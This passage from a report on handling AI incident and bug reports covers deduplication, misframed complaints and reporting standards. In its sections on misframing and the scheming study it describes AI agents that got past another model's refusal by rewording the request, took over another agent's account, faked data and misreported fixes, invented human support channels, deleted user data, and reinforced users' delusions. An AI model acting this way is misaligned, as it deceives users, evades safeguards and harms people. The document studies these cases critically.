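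One way around the problem is to ask the reporter, who knows most about the fault, to check for duplicates. GitHub's *Detecting Duplicate Issues* (2026) announced a feature that suggests up to three possible matches while the user is writing the report, so they can look at them and decide whether to continue. This works best for people who want their bug fixed and will take a minute to read. A frightened user who believes a chatbot is spying on them may well accept the first suggestion or give up.

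### Matching reports of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database has had an automatic matching tool since 2022, when three students at Oregon State University built one for its editors. *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* (Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson, 2022) explains that a neural network turns each report into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each incident's embedding is the average of its reports' embeddings. The tool compares a new submission with all the incidents and returns the closest.

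To test the tool, they removed reports from the database one at a time and checked whether it could match each to its own incident. It did so about 94% of the time, but was less reliable on short texts. They also suspected that incidents with few reports were less likely to get high scores. This would matter a good deal for new failures, because a failure that only one person has reported is the hardest to match, and the second report of it may well be attached to an older incident with more coverage.

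*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from the same database. The best model put the right incident among its top three suggestions for 98.2% of the test reports, against 58.4% for a standard keyword method. Its figure fell to 77.2% when it was given only the headline, which suggests how much accuracy would drop for a short complaint.

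Every report in that test belonged to an incident already on file. The model ranks the existing incidents, so it always puts one first, even when the report describes a new incident. An editor who sees three plausible suggestions may pick one even though none is right. To measure that risk, researchers would have to remove some incidents completely, submit their reports as if they were new, and check whether the scores were low enough to show that the reports matched no existing incident.

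*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger project in which nobody checks the matches. It gathered 264,776 news reports of AI incidents, too many to compare every pair. For each report, the system retrieves the 150 most similar by full text and the 150 most similar by extracted details such as the people, place and AI system involved. A classifier then predicts whether each candidate describes the same event.

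The classifier was right about 96.3% of the 244,489 pairs in the test. That figure is almost uninformative, because only about 4% of the pairs were true matches and a program that answered "different" every time would have scored 96.2%. The classifier found 82% of the true matches, but only 50.6% of the 14,959 pairs it called matches were correct. The test was hard because the non-matching pairs were chosen from reports that looked alike.

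Errors in matching pairs of reports also spread when a system builds groups from those pairs. If report A matches B and B matches C, the system may group all three even if A and C have nothing in common, and then add D because it matches C. When Zhang and colleagues joined reports this way, they got a single cluster of more than 260,000 reports, nearly the size of the whole collection.

Their solution was to admit a report to a group only if it matched every report already there, a rule known as complete-link clustering. This prevents one mistaken match from joining two large groups. UMC applies the same rule to vigiMatch. In a test with 351 real incidents, their system produced 476 clusters, so its remaining errors tend to split incidents. In the full collection, 16,197 of the 54,386 clusters contain only one report. Some of these must be events that a single outlet covered, and others are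 missed duplicates that failed to match one member of their proper group. A researcher looking for new failures among the single reports would have to read both.

The AI Incident Database leaves the decision to editors. In its guide, Atherton and McGregor warn that "similarity is not identity" when merging the names of companies, people and systems. A high similarity score might mean that two names belong to one company, but it might also pair a company with its subsidiary or its product. They also treat a resemblance between two incidents as an informal observation that doesn't justify a formal link. Editors have good reason to be careful with names, because the ordinary tools can't undo a merge. If an editor merges two different companies by mistake, the guide says to stop editing, because creating new entries to replace the lost one could make the damage worse.

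### Automatic closing on public trackers

The makers of AI coding tools now use their own models to sort complaints about those tools. The public GitHub tracker for Anthropic's Claude Code was receiving about 2,000 new reports a week in early 2026. *Find likely duplicate GitHub issues through parallel search and evidence filtering* describes the tracker's duplicate finder, in which a model summarises the new report, runs several searches at once, discards weak matches and posts links to the rest.

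The next steps have annoyed some users. azkore (2026), a user of the tool, published an analysis in *Claude Code Issue Tracker* that Claude had written at the user's request from public data of 14 March. According to the analysis, a second program closes the report three days after the comment unless the author objects with a thumbs-down. A third locks closed reports after a week, so that nobody can add to them. By the date of the data, 10,069 reports had been closed with the duplicate label, or 38% of all closures.

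The complaint about automatic duplicate finders is that they can hide an unfixed bug. A user reports the bug, and the program links the report to an earlier one that is also unresolved. The new report is then closed and locked. The user, who still has the bug, files another report, and the program matches it to the locked one.

azkore's main example is a bug that made custom names for saved sessions disappear. The analysis found twelve reports about it and closely related faults, four of them closed as duplicates. Users had worked out the cause: the program looked for the name only in the last part of a file, and after a few more exchanges the name was too far back to find. One user wrote that a new version had fixed the bug and that another, about three hours later, had brought it back. None of the twelve reports had a visible reply from Anthropic's staff.

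This is one group of bugs, chosen by a dissatisfied user, and Anthropic may have been discussing them internally. The analysis also doesn't estimate how many of the 10,069 closures were wrong. Many were probably right, because users of a popular product often run into the same fault. But silence counts as agreement under the three-day rule, and people who file a bug report may not look at it again that week.

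OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a similar duplicate finder. *Add issue deduplicator workflow (#4628)*, a change to the Codex code, gives a model the new report and up to 1,000 recent ones, open or closed. The model lists at most five possible duplicates, which a program posts in a comment. A later change, *Improve GitHub issue deduplication reliability*, adds a second search of only open reports for when the broad search fails.

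A new report that matches a closed one may be a regression, so closed reports are worth searching. The software company Elastic searches both open and closed reports. According to Elastic's *Duplicate Issue Detector*, its tool can post one notice for strong duplicates and a milder one for reports that are "highly related" but distinct. These notices resemble the two fields on the European drug form, and they give the model an alternative to guessing when it is unclear whether a report is a duplicate.

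The maintainers of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, use a more cautious system. *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* (Hernanz, 2026) describes an AI agent that spent an average of 30 minutes on each report, reading the discussion, searching for fixes and, where necessary, trying to reproduce the bug on several versions. The agent couldn't close reports itself, so maintainers read its evidence and decided which ones to close. Between 10 August and 4 September the project closed 1,462 reports, including some outside this review, and 278 of them were duplicates.

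Anyone who had taken part in a discussion could have the report reopened within 14 days by giving a reason, but only three reports were reopened. Hernanz takes this as a sign that most of the decisions were right, and they probably were, since people checked the evidence. But reopening is a weak test, because some of the reports were years old and the people who filed them may have moved on to other software. Reports closed in the last days of August also still had much of their 14 days left when Hernanz counted.

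The Next.js team has since begun letting agents close the clearest cases on their own, up to 25 a week. A second agent first looks for evidence that the report should stay open. This is sensible because a model asked to find duplicates will tend to find some. The team previously used a cruder method, closing reports after a long period without activity, and Hernanz admits that some of them should have stayed open.

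### What the mistakes cost

A missed duplicate usually wastes a little time, because somebody reads about the same problem twice. It also inflates counts, which is serious in drug safety, where a few extra reports can create a false signal. The European Medicines Agency cites an American database in which 20% of 141 reports linking quinine to a blood disorder were duplicates.

A false merge can do far more harm if it hides a new failure. Suppose a chatbot has long given some users wrong doses for common painkillers, and the company has an entry for this. After an update, the chatbot starts to confuse two drugs with similar names. The first complaint mentions a chatbot, a medicine and a wrong dose, so a matcher attaches it to the old entry, and does the same with later complaints. The company sees a known problem becoming slightly more common, and no one investigates the new one.

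Even rough estimates of the harm from each kind of mistake determine how sure the matcher should be before it merges two reports. Suppose a missed duplicate wastes 10 minutes of a reviewer's time, and a false merge that hides a new failure does harm equal to 500 minutes. If two reports match with probability *p*, merging them has an expected loss of 500 × (1 − *p*) minutes, and keeping them separate has an expected loss of 10 × *p* minutes. Merging has the lower expected loss only if *p* is above 500/510, or about 98%. The two complaints about the coding agent reached 96% when they named the same operating system, so under these assumptions they should stay separate.

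Most false merges are less harmful than that. If a company mistakenly merges two reports of invented court citations, it loses almost nothing, because the fault is already familiar. A company could therefore merge well-understood complaints freely and require stronger evidence when a report contains a detail that no other report in the group shares, such as a drug name or a new version number. The harm also depends on whether anyone can undo the merge. The European procedure keeps the originals, so a mistake can be fixed by changing some links. A mistake is harder to fix when a public tracker has locked the report, because the person best placed to explain why it is different can no longer comment on it.

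A recipient who never merges reports may overlook a new failure, just as one who merges too many may. Before its clean-up, Next.js had 2,244 open reports, and Hernanz writes that duplicates, fixed bugs and reports about unsupported versions were burying current faults. Keeping uncertain cases apart works for a drug regulator partly because it has staff to go through them. A company that receives 2,000 reports a week needs some way to group them, even provisionally.

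Duplicate reports can be useful, although GitHub calls them one of the biggest drains on maintainers' time. *Duplicate Bug Reports Considered Harmful… Really?* (Bettenburg et al., 2008) describes a survey in which most developers had come across duplicates, but few thought them a serious problem. Some said the extra information helped them fix bugs faster. Duplicates from Eclipse often contained details missing from the original report, and adding them improved the performance of software that assigned bugs to developers. The paper recommends merging the contents of duplicates instead of throwing them away.

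These two views are compatible, since reading a duplicate takes time whether or not it contains anything useful. The 2008 study is old, and it looked at reports that people wrote by hand about a tool for programmers. An AI company can expect many complaints that add nothing to the hundreds it already has. But the Claude Code example fits the older finding well. Different users supplied the cause, possible fixes and the versions in which the bug disappeared and came back, and a maintainer who read only the first report would have missed most of this.

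Duplicate reports may be more useful for AI than for ordinary software, because AI failures are harder to reproduce. A single complaint about dangerous advice could come from one strange conversation. A second complaint, from an unrelated person who describes the problem in different words, may be the first evidence that the failure recurs, unless both people used the same AI tool to look for faults.

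## Misframed reports: real observations under a wrong description

In a misframed report, the observation may be accurate, but the category, cause or interpretation is wrong. The earlier complaint about a spying chatbot is misframed if the chatbot did name the user's town but wasn't spying. Matching reports by their wording works only if the wording fits what happened. Two people who see the same fault may describe it differently, one as a glitch and the other as a betrayal, and both may be wrong about the cause.

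A misframed report contains a real observation, unlike an error, where the observation is wrong, or a fabrication, where the reporter made it up. The report is an error if the user misread the answer and the chatbot never named the town, and a fabrication if the user edited the screenshot. The recipient can close either kind once the conversation log shows that the chatbot didn't name the town. The observation in a misframed report still needs explaining, but a recipient who rejects the reporter's theory can easily dismiss the observation too.

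### How descriptions go wrong

Some people report expected behaviour as a failure. Refusals are a common example, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their scoring model to exclude most posts about them, because an AI that declines a harmful request is doing what its developer intended. Other reports mix expected behaviour with something more unusual. One user complained that Google's Gemini had used stored information about their past work without consent. An assistant with a memory feature is supposed to use what it stores. But when the user asked how Gemini knew, its written reasoning contained a plan to hide the source, and it claimed to have made a logical guess. A reviewer who closed the report as "memory feature working normally" would have missed this concealment.

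A real failure can also end up in the wrong category. The study's examples of harm from "scheming-related" incidents include an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency treasury. A stranger asked it for a small sum and manipulated it into sending 5.2% of all the tokens, worth about $270,000. That is a security failure, and the researchers accept that it could happen without any scheming by the agent. The maintainers of curl and Linux often receive ordinary bugs filed as security vulnerabilities. News coverage can also make a laboratory result sound like a real-world event. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* notes that most coverage of an AI system resorting to blackmail did not make clear that researchers had repeatedly tried to get the model to do it.

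Many reports attribute an intention to the AI. In a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, reprinted in Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, a user in Louisiana said ChatGPT had deliberately induced weeks of delusion to extract information. The user could see what ChatGPT wrote but not why. Researchers can make the same mistake. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a LessWrong post, describes a test in which OpenAI's model o1 appeared to scheme because the scoring system had counted an empty file as a covert violation.

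Users often ask the chatbot to explain itself and treat the answer as a confession. In one complaint to the FTC, a self-described independent researcher reported that ChatGPT had admitted it was dangerous and had been programmed to deceive. A chatbot generally has no reliable access to the causes of its earlier answers. It produces a plausible reply, and an accusing question often leads to an apology. In the scheming study, a coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a dashboard, faked data to make the fix look real, and then explained that it did so "so you'd stop being angry". Asking the agent again can't confirm that motive, though the user can check whether the dashboard works and whether the data are fake.

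Some reports describe a real problem that the AI did not cause. Gizmodo obtained 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the FTC had received over about a year. Some came from people who could not cancel a subscription or had lost money to fake ChatGPT websites, which may not have contained any AI. These complaints are legitimate, but billing or fraud staff should handle them, and including them in a count of AI misbehaviour makes the count less useful.

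### When Claude seemed to get worse

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had got worse. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blog post by one of these users, describes "dumber edits", lost context and contradictions in the programming tool Claude Code. Some users suspected that Anthropic was making the models worse on purpose, for instance to cope with high demand.

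On 9 September, Anthropic published a notice, *Model output quality* (2025), confirming that the quality of its models' output had declined. One bug had affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater effect from 29 August. Another had affected Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected the older Opus 3. The software developer Willison (2025) noted on his blog that the company had already reported separate bugs that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

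Anthropic published a technical account on 17 September. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarises it as describing three independent faults: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often.

The users were therefore right that quality had dropped, but probably wrong about the reason. Anthropic denied in its notice that it ever intentionally lowers quality, whether because of demand or for any other reason. Outsiders have only the company's word for that, but the faults it described, such as stray characters in answers, don't look like attempts to save money.

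Anthropic opened an incident about four weeks after the first bug began. This time the recipient misframed the reports. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the complaints initially looked like normal variation in performance. That was a reasonable first guess, since a chatbot's answers vary anyway and some users of any popular model will say it has got worse.

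Several things made the link hard to see. The faults overlapped, and Sonnet 4 had two of them at once for about ten days. The faults produced different symptoms, but users reported them under the same general complaint. Anthropic also runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so the same request could take different routes. Because the failures were rare, an engineer who repeated a user's request would probably have seen nothing wrong, although someone who sent hundreds of requests a day could get bad answers regularly.

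Anthropic thanked users for "detailed community reports" that helped it identify and isolate the bugs. A report that "Claude is getting dumber" is nearly useless on its own. If it includes a date, a model name and an example of the output, an engineer can check whether the bad answers cluster on certain days or servers, regardless of whether the user blames a bug or corporate greed.

### What the scheming study counted

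Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The AI has to act against the intentions of its users or developers, and it has to conceal something. They call a behaviour "scheming-related" if it has only one of these features, so a single action that departs from the user's instructions can be enough.

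The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI and contained either a term related to scheming or an expression of shock or fear. Each post also had to include an image or a link to a shared conversation. The search therefore selected posts partly by how alarmed their writers were. The first automatic screen had instructions to keep borderline posts.

The model that scored the remaining posts, Claude Opus 4.6, had much stricter instructions. A post without a transcript was supposed to score 0, however dramatic the claim. Besides refusals, the prompt listed ordinary errors, complaints about political bias, jailbreaks, role-play about consciousness, advertising and jokes as common false alarms. The 698 incidents that reached the threshold of 5 were distributed like this:

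| Score | What the scoring guide requires, in short | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A scheming-related explanation is more plausible than an ordinary one, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of something that is clearly not an ordinary error | 29 |
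| 8 | As above, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

About 74% of the incidents received the lowest qualifying score. Only 30 (4%) scored high enough to rule out an ordinary error under the guide.

In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a popular charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing the maintainer of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like this. The behaviour was unwelcome, but a public blog post is not covert. According to the study's appendix, the agent also resubmitted its code under a different persona, which comes closer to concealment.

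Some of the lower-scoring incidents fit the word "scheming" better. When Gemini refused to transcribe a video for Claude Code, Claude Code reworded the request as help for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. Another agent lost access to the chat service Discord and took over a second agent's account to keep posting. In both cases, what the agents did is reason for concern, however one interprets their motives.

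Other incidents look like mistakes. A user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the D: drive. The researchers write that limited ability may explain the more severe harms they found better than a hidden goal does, and that scheming is difficult to establish conclusively in any single incident. They also advise caution where the main evidence is the model's written reasoning, because that reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the output.

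The count also has small problems. After software wrongly merged five posts about Replit, the researchers separated them into five incidents. By their own descriptions, the posts concern one deleted database, a later report of the same deletion, one erased codebase, a follow-up to that report, and a round-up of destructive actions by several companies' agents. That looks like two events and a summary. Three surplus incidents out of 698 hardly matter, but the researchers did not check groups of fewer than three posts by hand.

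So the study is good evidence that users have publicly documented several hundred cases in which an AI seemed to exceed its instructions or give a false account of what it had done, but it is not evidence of 698 cases of scheming. The researchers mostly write "scheming-related", and one of their charts calls the cases "AI misalignment incidents", which fits better. But the paper's title, *Scheming in the wild*, leaves out "related", and so does later press coverage. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* reports "nearly 700 incidents of scheming". It also gives the number of transcripts as 18,000 instead of 183,420.

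The OECD's automated monitor, another database, then recorded news coverage of the study as an event, titled *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). The stated reason is that the article describes AI systems that have directly caused harm. That is true of the cases in the study, but the entry counts research about hundreds of events as one more event.

Recording misalignment and covertness separately would have produced a better label. The scoring model did rate each post on both features individually, so the researchers could publish how many incidents had both. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, scores overreach and deception on separate scales in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. A reader who thinks an incident was a clumsy mistake can then dispute the deception score but still agree that the agent went too far.

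### How many bug reports describe bugs

*It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (Herzig, Just and Zeller, 2013) measured how often people file software reports under the wrong category. It examined 7,401 reports from five open-source Java projects, all of which developers had accepted and marked as fixed. Herzig read each report and its discussion, looked at the code change if the cause was still unclear, and assigned a category under fixed rules. The reports he considered misfiled were then reclassified by Just, who had not seen the new categories, and the two settled their disagreements together. The inspections took about 725 hours.

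| What the report actually concerned | Share of reports filed as bugs |
|---|---|
| A bug | 66.2% |
| Other work, such as cleaning up code or fixing tests | 13.0% |
| An improvement to something that already worked | 9.0% |
| Documentation | 5.1% |
| A new feature | 3.9% |
| Reorganising code | 2.8% |

In the study, 33.8% of the reports filed as bugs were something else. Developers had acted on every one of these reports, so the wrong label does not mean they were worthless. For example, a user who follows an incorrect manual and fails has found a real problem, even though the program works.

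Herzig and colleagues suspect that users and developers see the product differently. Users tend to call any unexpected behaviour a bug. Many trackers also select "bug" by default, and once a developer has fixed the problem, there is little reason to correct the label.

Mistakes in the other direction were much rarer. Of the reports filed as feature requests, 2.8% were bugs, as were 2.3% of those filed as improvements. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) repeated the exercise with 11,295 reports filed as bugs. In the median project, 42.3% of them were not bugs, while 1.3% of a sample of other reports were bugs. People seem to choose a category that is too serious far more often than one that is not serious enough. If AI complaints follow the same pattern, "the model deceived me" needs more scrutiny than "the model got this wrong".

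The rate depends heavily on the definition and the workplace. *Issue Report Validation in an Industrial Context* (2023) found that 13.25% of 1,200 reports at the company Softtech were not issues, though the share ranged from zero in one project to about a quarter in another. *A Bug or a Suggestion?* (2019) estimated that 10% to 15% of the reports in its GitHub data were in the wrong category. Herzig and colleagues acknowledge that different rules would have changed their result.

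Automating this work is hard. In *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports*, Gön, Dinç and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose among seven explanations for why a report did not need a change to the code. These included a faulty configuration, an outdated version, a fault in someone else's software and a product that was working as designed. The best setup scored 0.66 on a scale where 1 means finding every case in each category without false alarms. It did much better on faults that nobody could reproduce than on outdated versions, where no setup scored above 0.29.

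### Complaints that arrive in the terms of a delusion

Misframing matters most when the AI's failure has affected the judgement of the person reporting it. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reported that an FTC database used by law enforcement contained about 200 complaints about major AI companies. Complaints about mental health stood out among those that Gizmodo obtained.

Some reports are easy to follow. A mother in Utah reported that her son was having a delusional breakdown, and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him his parents were dangerous. A user in Virginia described weeks of conversations in which ChatGPT presented murder investigations, surveillance and assassination threats as real. The user stayed awake for more than 24 hours, afraid of being killed, but by the time of the complaint had realised that the danger wasn't real.

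Other users seem to have still held their false beliefs when they wrote their reports. A user in North Carolina accused ChatGPT of stealing more than 240 inventions and a "soulprint", and of using it "psychologically" against its owner. The user also wrote that the system had admitted everything, and ended by asking for help and describing feeling very alone. If that is accurate, a chatbot may have agreed with a distressed person's false beliefs for days, which is a serious failure whether or not anything was stolen. A busy reader might miss it by filing the report under copyright or discarding it.

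The complaint with the most usable detail came from a user in Washington, who gave the date, the model and the length of the session, which was 57 minutes and 71 exchanges. ChatGPT repeatedly assured the user that they were not hallucinating, then later said that its assurances might have been hallucinations. An engineer with access to the account could find this conversation within minutes. The complaint is also one of the strangest to read. It mixes these facts with talk of "recursion" and "containment", and describes itself as testimony "from within the system itself". This suggests that ChatGPT helped write it. If so, the clinical language is also the chatbot's output, not an independent assessment.

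Gizmodo could not verify the complaints because the FTC had removed identifying details. The complaints also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's illness, since some of these people may have been unwell before they started using it.

A filter that suits one kind of failure can remove evidence of another. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their scoring model that posts by people who seemed paranoid were not credible evidence of scheming. That rule is fair for scheming, but a company looking for chatbots that reinforce delusions would need those posts. Their list of harms includes a lawsuit, reported by Reuters, over a murder-suicide in which a chatbot had allegedly validated paranoid beliefs. The case qualified through a news agency and a court filing, but posts the user with those beliefs had written a month earlier might well have scored 0.

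### Keeping the reporter's words

Pharmacovigilance has a practical way to handle reports from people who may have misunderstood what happened to them. The standard international form for case reports has one field for the reaction in the reporter's own words and another for a code from a list of standard medical terms. It also has a separate place for the reporter's views on the diagnosis and cause. The company or authority that forwards the report can enter a different diagnosis in another field and explain there why it disagrees.

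If a patient writes "my heart was trying to escape", an assessor can code this as palpitations and add that a panic attack seems more likely. If several patients on the same drug later turn out to have a dangerous heart rhythm, another assessor can reread the original words and reconsider. The form also records whether a health professional has confirmed a reaction that a member of the public reported. "False" in that field means only that nobody has confirmed the reaction, not that it didn't happen.

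An AI company could use a similar record. This one is based on a complaint to the FTC from a chronically ill user in Pennsylvania:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter's words | "The bot later admitted that no humans were ever contacted" |
| Observation | ChatGPT claimed several times that it had alerted human support staff and saved the user's writing. The user got back mostly blank, partial or rewritten documents. |
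| Reporter's interpretation | ChatGPT knowingly deceived a sick person, because its makers programmed it to put the brand first. |
| Assessor's interpretation | The model probably claimed actions that it had no means of carrying out, then invented a motive when the user asked for one. |
| What would settle it | The conversation log, and a list of the tools that the model could use at the time. |

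The observation row is the most useful for triage because it can be compared with reports that use other words. In the scheming study, a user found that xAI's chatbot Grok had spent months inventing review queues, ticket numbers and channels to human staff. The study classified this as "strategic deception", while the Pennsylvania user complained of medical and emotional harm. Both reports describe a chatbot telling a user that people are dealing with a problem when nobody is, but someone searching by label would not connect them.

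Filling in five fields for every complaint would take too long, and most complaints about invented court citations don't need it. A language model could draft the observation for the rest, but its summary may be wrong, so the company has to keep the original text where a reviewer can see it.

### Can a company explain everything away?

An AI company that reinterprets complaints about its own product has a conflict of interest. It can turn "your chatbot lied to me" into "the user misunderstood a known limitation", and a pattern of harm into a series of user errors. People who complained about Claude in August 2025 had reason to worry about this, since their complaints were accurate and Anthropic took weeks to confirm them. "Working as designed" is an especially convenient verdict for a company, and Gön and colleagues cite a study in which it accounted for 45% of invalid defects. Even when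 the verdict is true, the behaviour may be harmful, as when a chatbot designed to be agreeable agrees with a user's delusion.

Taking every report literally isn't workable, because the company would then have to investigate claims such as the theft of a soulprint. Recording the reporter's and the assessor's opinions in separate fields stops the assessor's from replacing the reporter's. An auditor can read both, count how often the company prefers the more comfortable explanation, and check a sample against the logs.

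Drug regulators also don't let companies leave out a case because its cause is in doubt. The *E2D Guideline* from the ICH, the body that harmonises drug rules between countries, treats a spontaneously reported event as a suspected reaction for reporting purposes, even if its relationship to the drug is unknown or unstated. Under an equivalent rule for AI, the company would count the Pennsylvania complaint whether or not anyone there believed that the chatbot meant to deceive.

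Keeping both the reporter's words and the company's explanation protects the public only if someone outside the company can read them. In a private database, a wrong explanation can sit uncorrected beside the original report for years. It also helps to test the company's explanation against the pattern of bad answers. If the complaints about Claude had been normal variation, bad answers should have been spread fairly evenly over models and dates. A company that closes complaints with an explanation of this kind should have to show that it checked the pattern.

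## What a report must contain before it is examined

Checking a complaint against the logs takes time, so most recipients set a minimum standard that a report has to meet first. The standard depends on what they plan to do with the report. A drug regulator needs to know that a real patient may have had a reaction, a programmer needs to see the fault happen, and the editors of an incident database need an event they can document.

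### Minimum standards in the three fields

In pharmacovigilance, a report is a valid case if it has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and a suspected reaction. The ICH guideline includes minimum criteria in its definition of a case report, and European regulators require all four, according to Pharma Now, a drug industry site. An age, a sex or a set of initials is normally enough to make a patient identifiable, and nobody has to give a name, because the aim is to make sure that the patient exists.

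Once a report meets the criteria, the company's deadline for passing it to the regulator starts to run. Under European rules, the company should keep an incomplete report on file and try to get the missing details. EFPIA (2016), the trade body for European drug makers, objected that the criteria for patients and reporters had become so strict that more cases would be invalid.

Software maintainers usually want a version number and a reproducer, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, insist on the reproducer. A good reproducer can be very short, such as a ten-line file that crashes the program whenever someone opens it. After a fix, the maintainer can open the same file again to see whether the program still crashes. A maintainer who can't make the fault happen will typically ask for more information, and close the report if none arrives.

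The AI Incident Database has a test of five questions, which Atherton and McGregor set out in their guide:

1. Did a specific event, or a traceable series of events, take place?
2. Was an AI system involved, even if nobody knows the exact model?
3. Did the AI help to cause what happened?
4. Did anyone or anything suffer harm, or come close to it?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

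For the third question, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A leak of employees' data through ordinary security mistakes fails this test, even if the company was collecting the data for an AI programme. For the fourth, a near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot's dangerous movement is near harm if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

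The guide also lists material that editors normally exclude, such as routine outages, errors that never leave testing or a private draft, and demonstrations of attacks that nobody has used. A source of this kind can still qualify if it documents a concrete event that passes the test for an incident. Without such an event, a researcher's reproducible method for tricking a chatbot into revealing passwords does not count as an incident.

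### One complaint under each standard

Suppose a woman sends this email to the maker of a chatbot:

> Last Tuesday my father, who is 71, asked your chatbot about having a tooth out. It told him to stop taking his blood thinner. He missed two doses and felt faint before his dentist told him to start again. He has deleted the chat.

| Standard | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacovigilance, treating the chatbot as the suspect product | Valid case | It has a patient, a reporter, a product and a suspected reaction. Nobody has to show that the missed doses made him faint. |
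| Software | Incomplete | It gives no version, prompt or transcript, so an engineer has nothing to run. |
| AI Incident Database | Not yet an incident | It arguably passes the first four questions, but the only source is a private email. |

The database could accept the story if the woman published it. Atherton and McGregor allow a first-hand social media post as the main source when it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it. They advise against using screenshots and reposts whose origin nobody can trace.

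If the father had read the advice and ignored it, the complaint would also fail the drug standard, because there would be no reaction. The database's editors would usually treat it as an issue or a product error. But the fault would be the same to an engineer, and the next person might follow the advice.

### Which failures companies accept

AI companies' bounty programmes limit the subject of a report as well as its contents. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the rules at three companies. The table combines information from the post and OpenAI's announcement.

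| Programme | Examples of what it covers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Hijacked agents, harmful agent actions, leaks of company secrets, ways around account bans | No jailbreaks or general breaches of content policy |
| Google's AI bounty | Rogue actions, leaks of users' data, theft of a model | No hallucinations or content that breaks policy |
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | New jailbreaks that unlock detailed answers to a fixed set of harmful biology questions | Open only to approved applicants, who sign a non-disclosure agreement |

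The complaint about the blood thinner fits none of these programmes well. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy, but the woman is unlikely to know the remedy. According to the forum post, OpenAI excludes disallowed content because such cases are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". That is a reasonable basis for deciding which reports to pay for, but not which to read, because a failure that is hard to fix may still be new and dangerous.

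Some programmes for the most dangerous jailbreaks are closed to the public. OpenAI (2025) ran one on biological risks that admitted people by application and invitation, and a non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. Secrecy makes sense when a successful entry shows how to get weapons advice from a model, but it also prevents outsiders from learning what a good report looks like.

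### What forms leave out, and the FLARE-AI design

The most detailed comparison of reporting forms is in *FLARE-AI*, a paper by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at the machine learning conference ICML. They surveyed 12 systems run or proposed by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, then built their own.

The project grew out of a 2025 proposal for a standard report on AI flaws. A flaw here is any condition or behaviour that allows someone or something to violate a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has occurred. Longpre and Appel wanted each report to include the system, the time, a description, steps to reproduce the flaw, the policies it violates and tags to help set priorities. They also proposed a central organisation that would pass reports on to every affected company.

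Across the 12 systems, the number of compulsory fields ranged from 4 to about 20. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had 7 fields in total, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's, the AI Incident Database's and that of the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies handle shared vulnerabilities.

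Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model. A person can use Claude, for example, through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or another company's product, such as Cursor. Most forms collected only the model's name or left the rest to an open text box.

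Recipients also wanted to know whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to. Publication makes a report more urgent because attackers may read about the flaw too. Only the CERT and Google forms had a field for this, though it is one of the few technical questions that almost any reporter can answer.

Security researchers, who would fill in the forms, worried that too many required fields would discourage people. They asked for an "unknown" option where a question requires specialist knowledge. Academics doubted that a reporter could tell whether training data or hidden instructions had caused a problem, especially in a closed system.

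FLARE-AI tries to satisfy both groups by showing people only the questions that apply to them. The form starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The first two answers determine which questions come next. A "yes" to the third stops the submission and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such evidence can itself be a crime. Of the 12 systems surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this.

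The form has six required fields, covering the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the impact and the time. Contact details are optional. People who know more can fill in up to 30 fields. The form then produces a JSON-LD file, which labels each piece of information so that other software can interpret it. A company's program could use the labels to sort reports by model before anyone reads them. The reporter can download the file or choose organisations to receive it.

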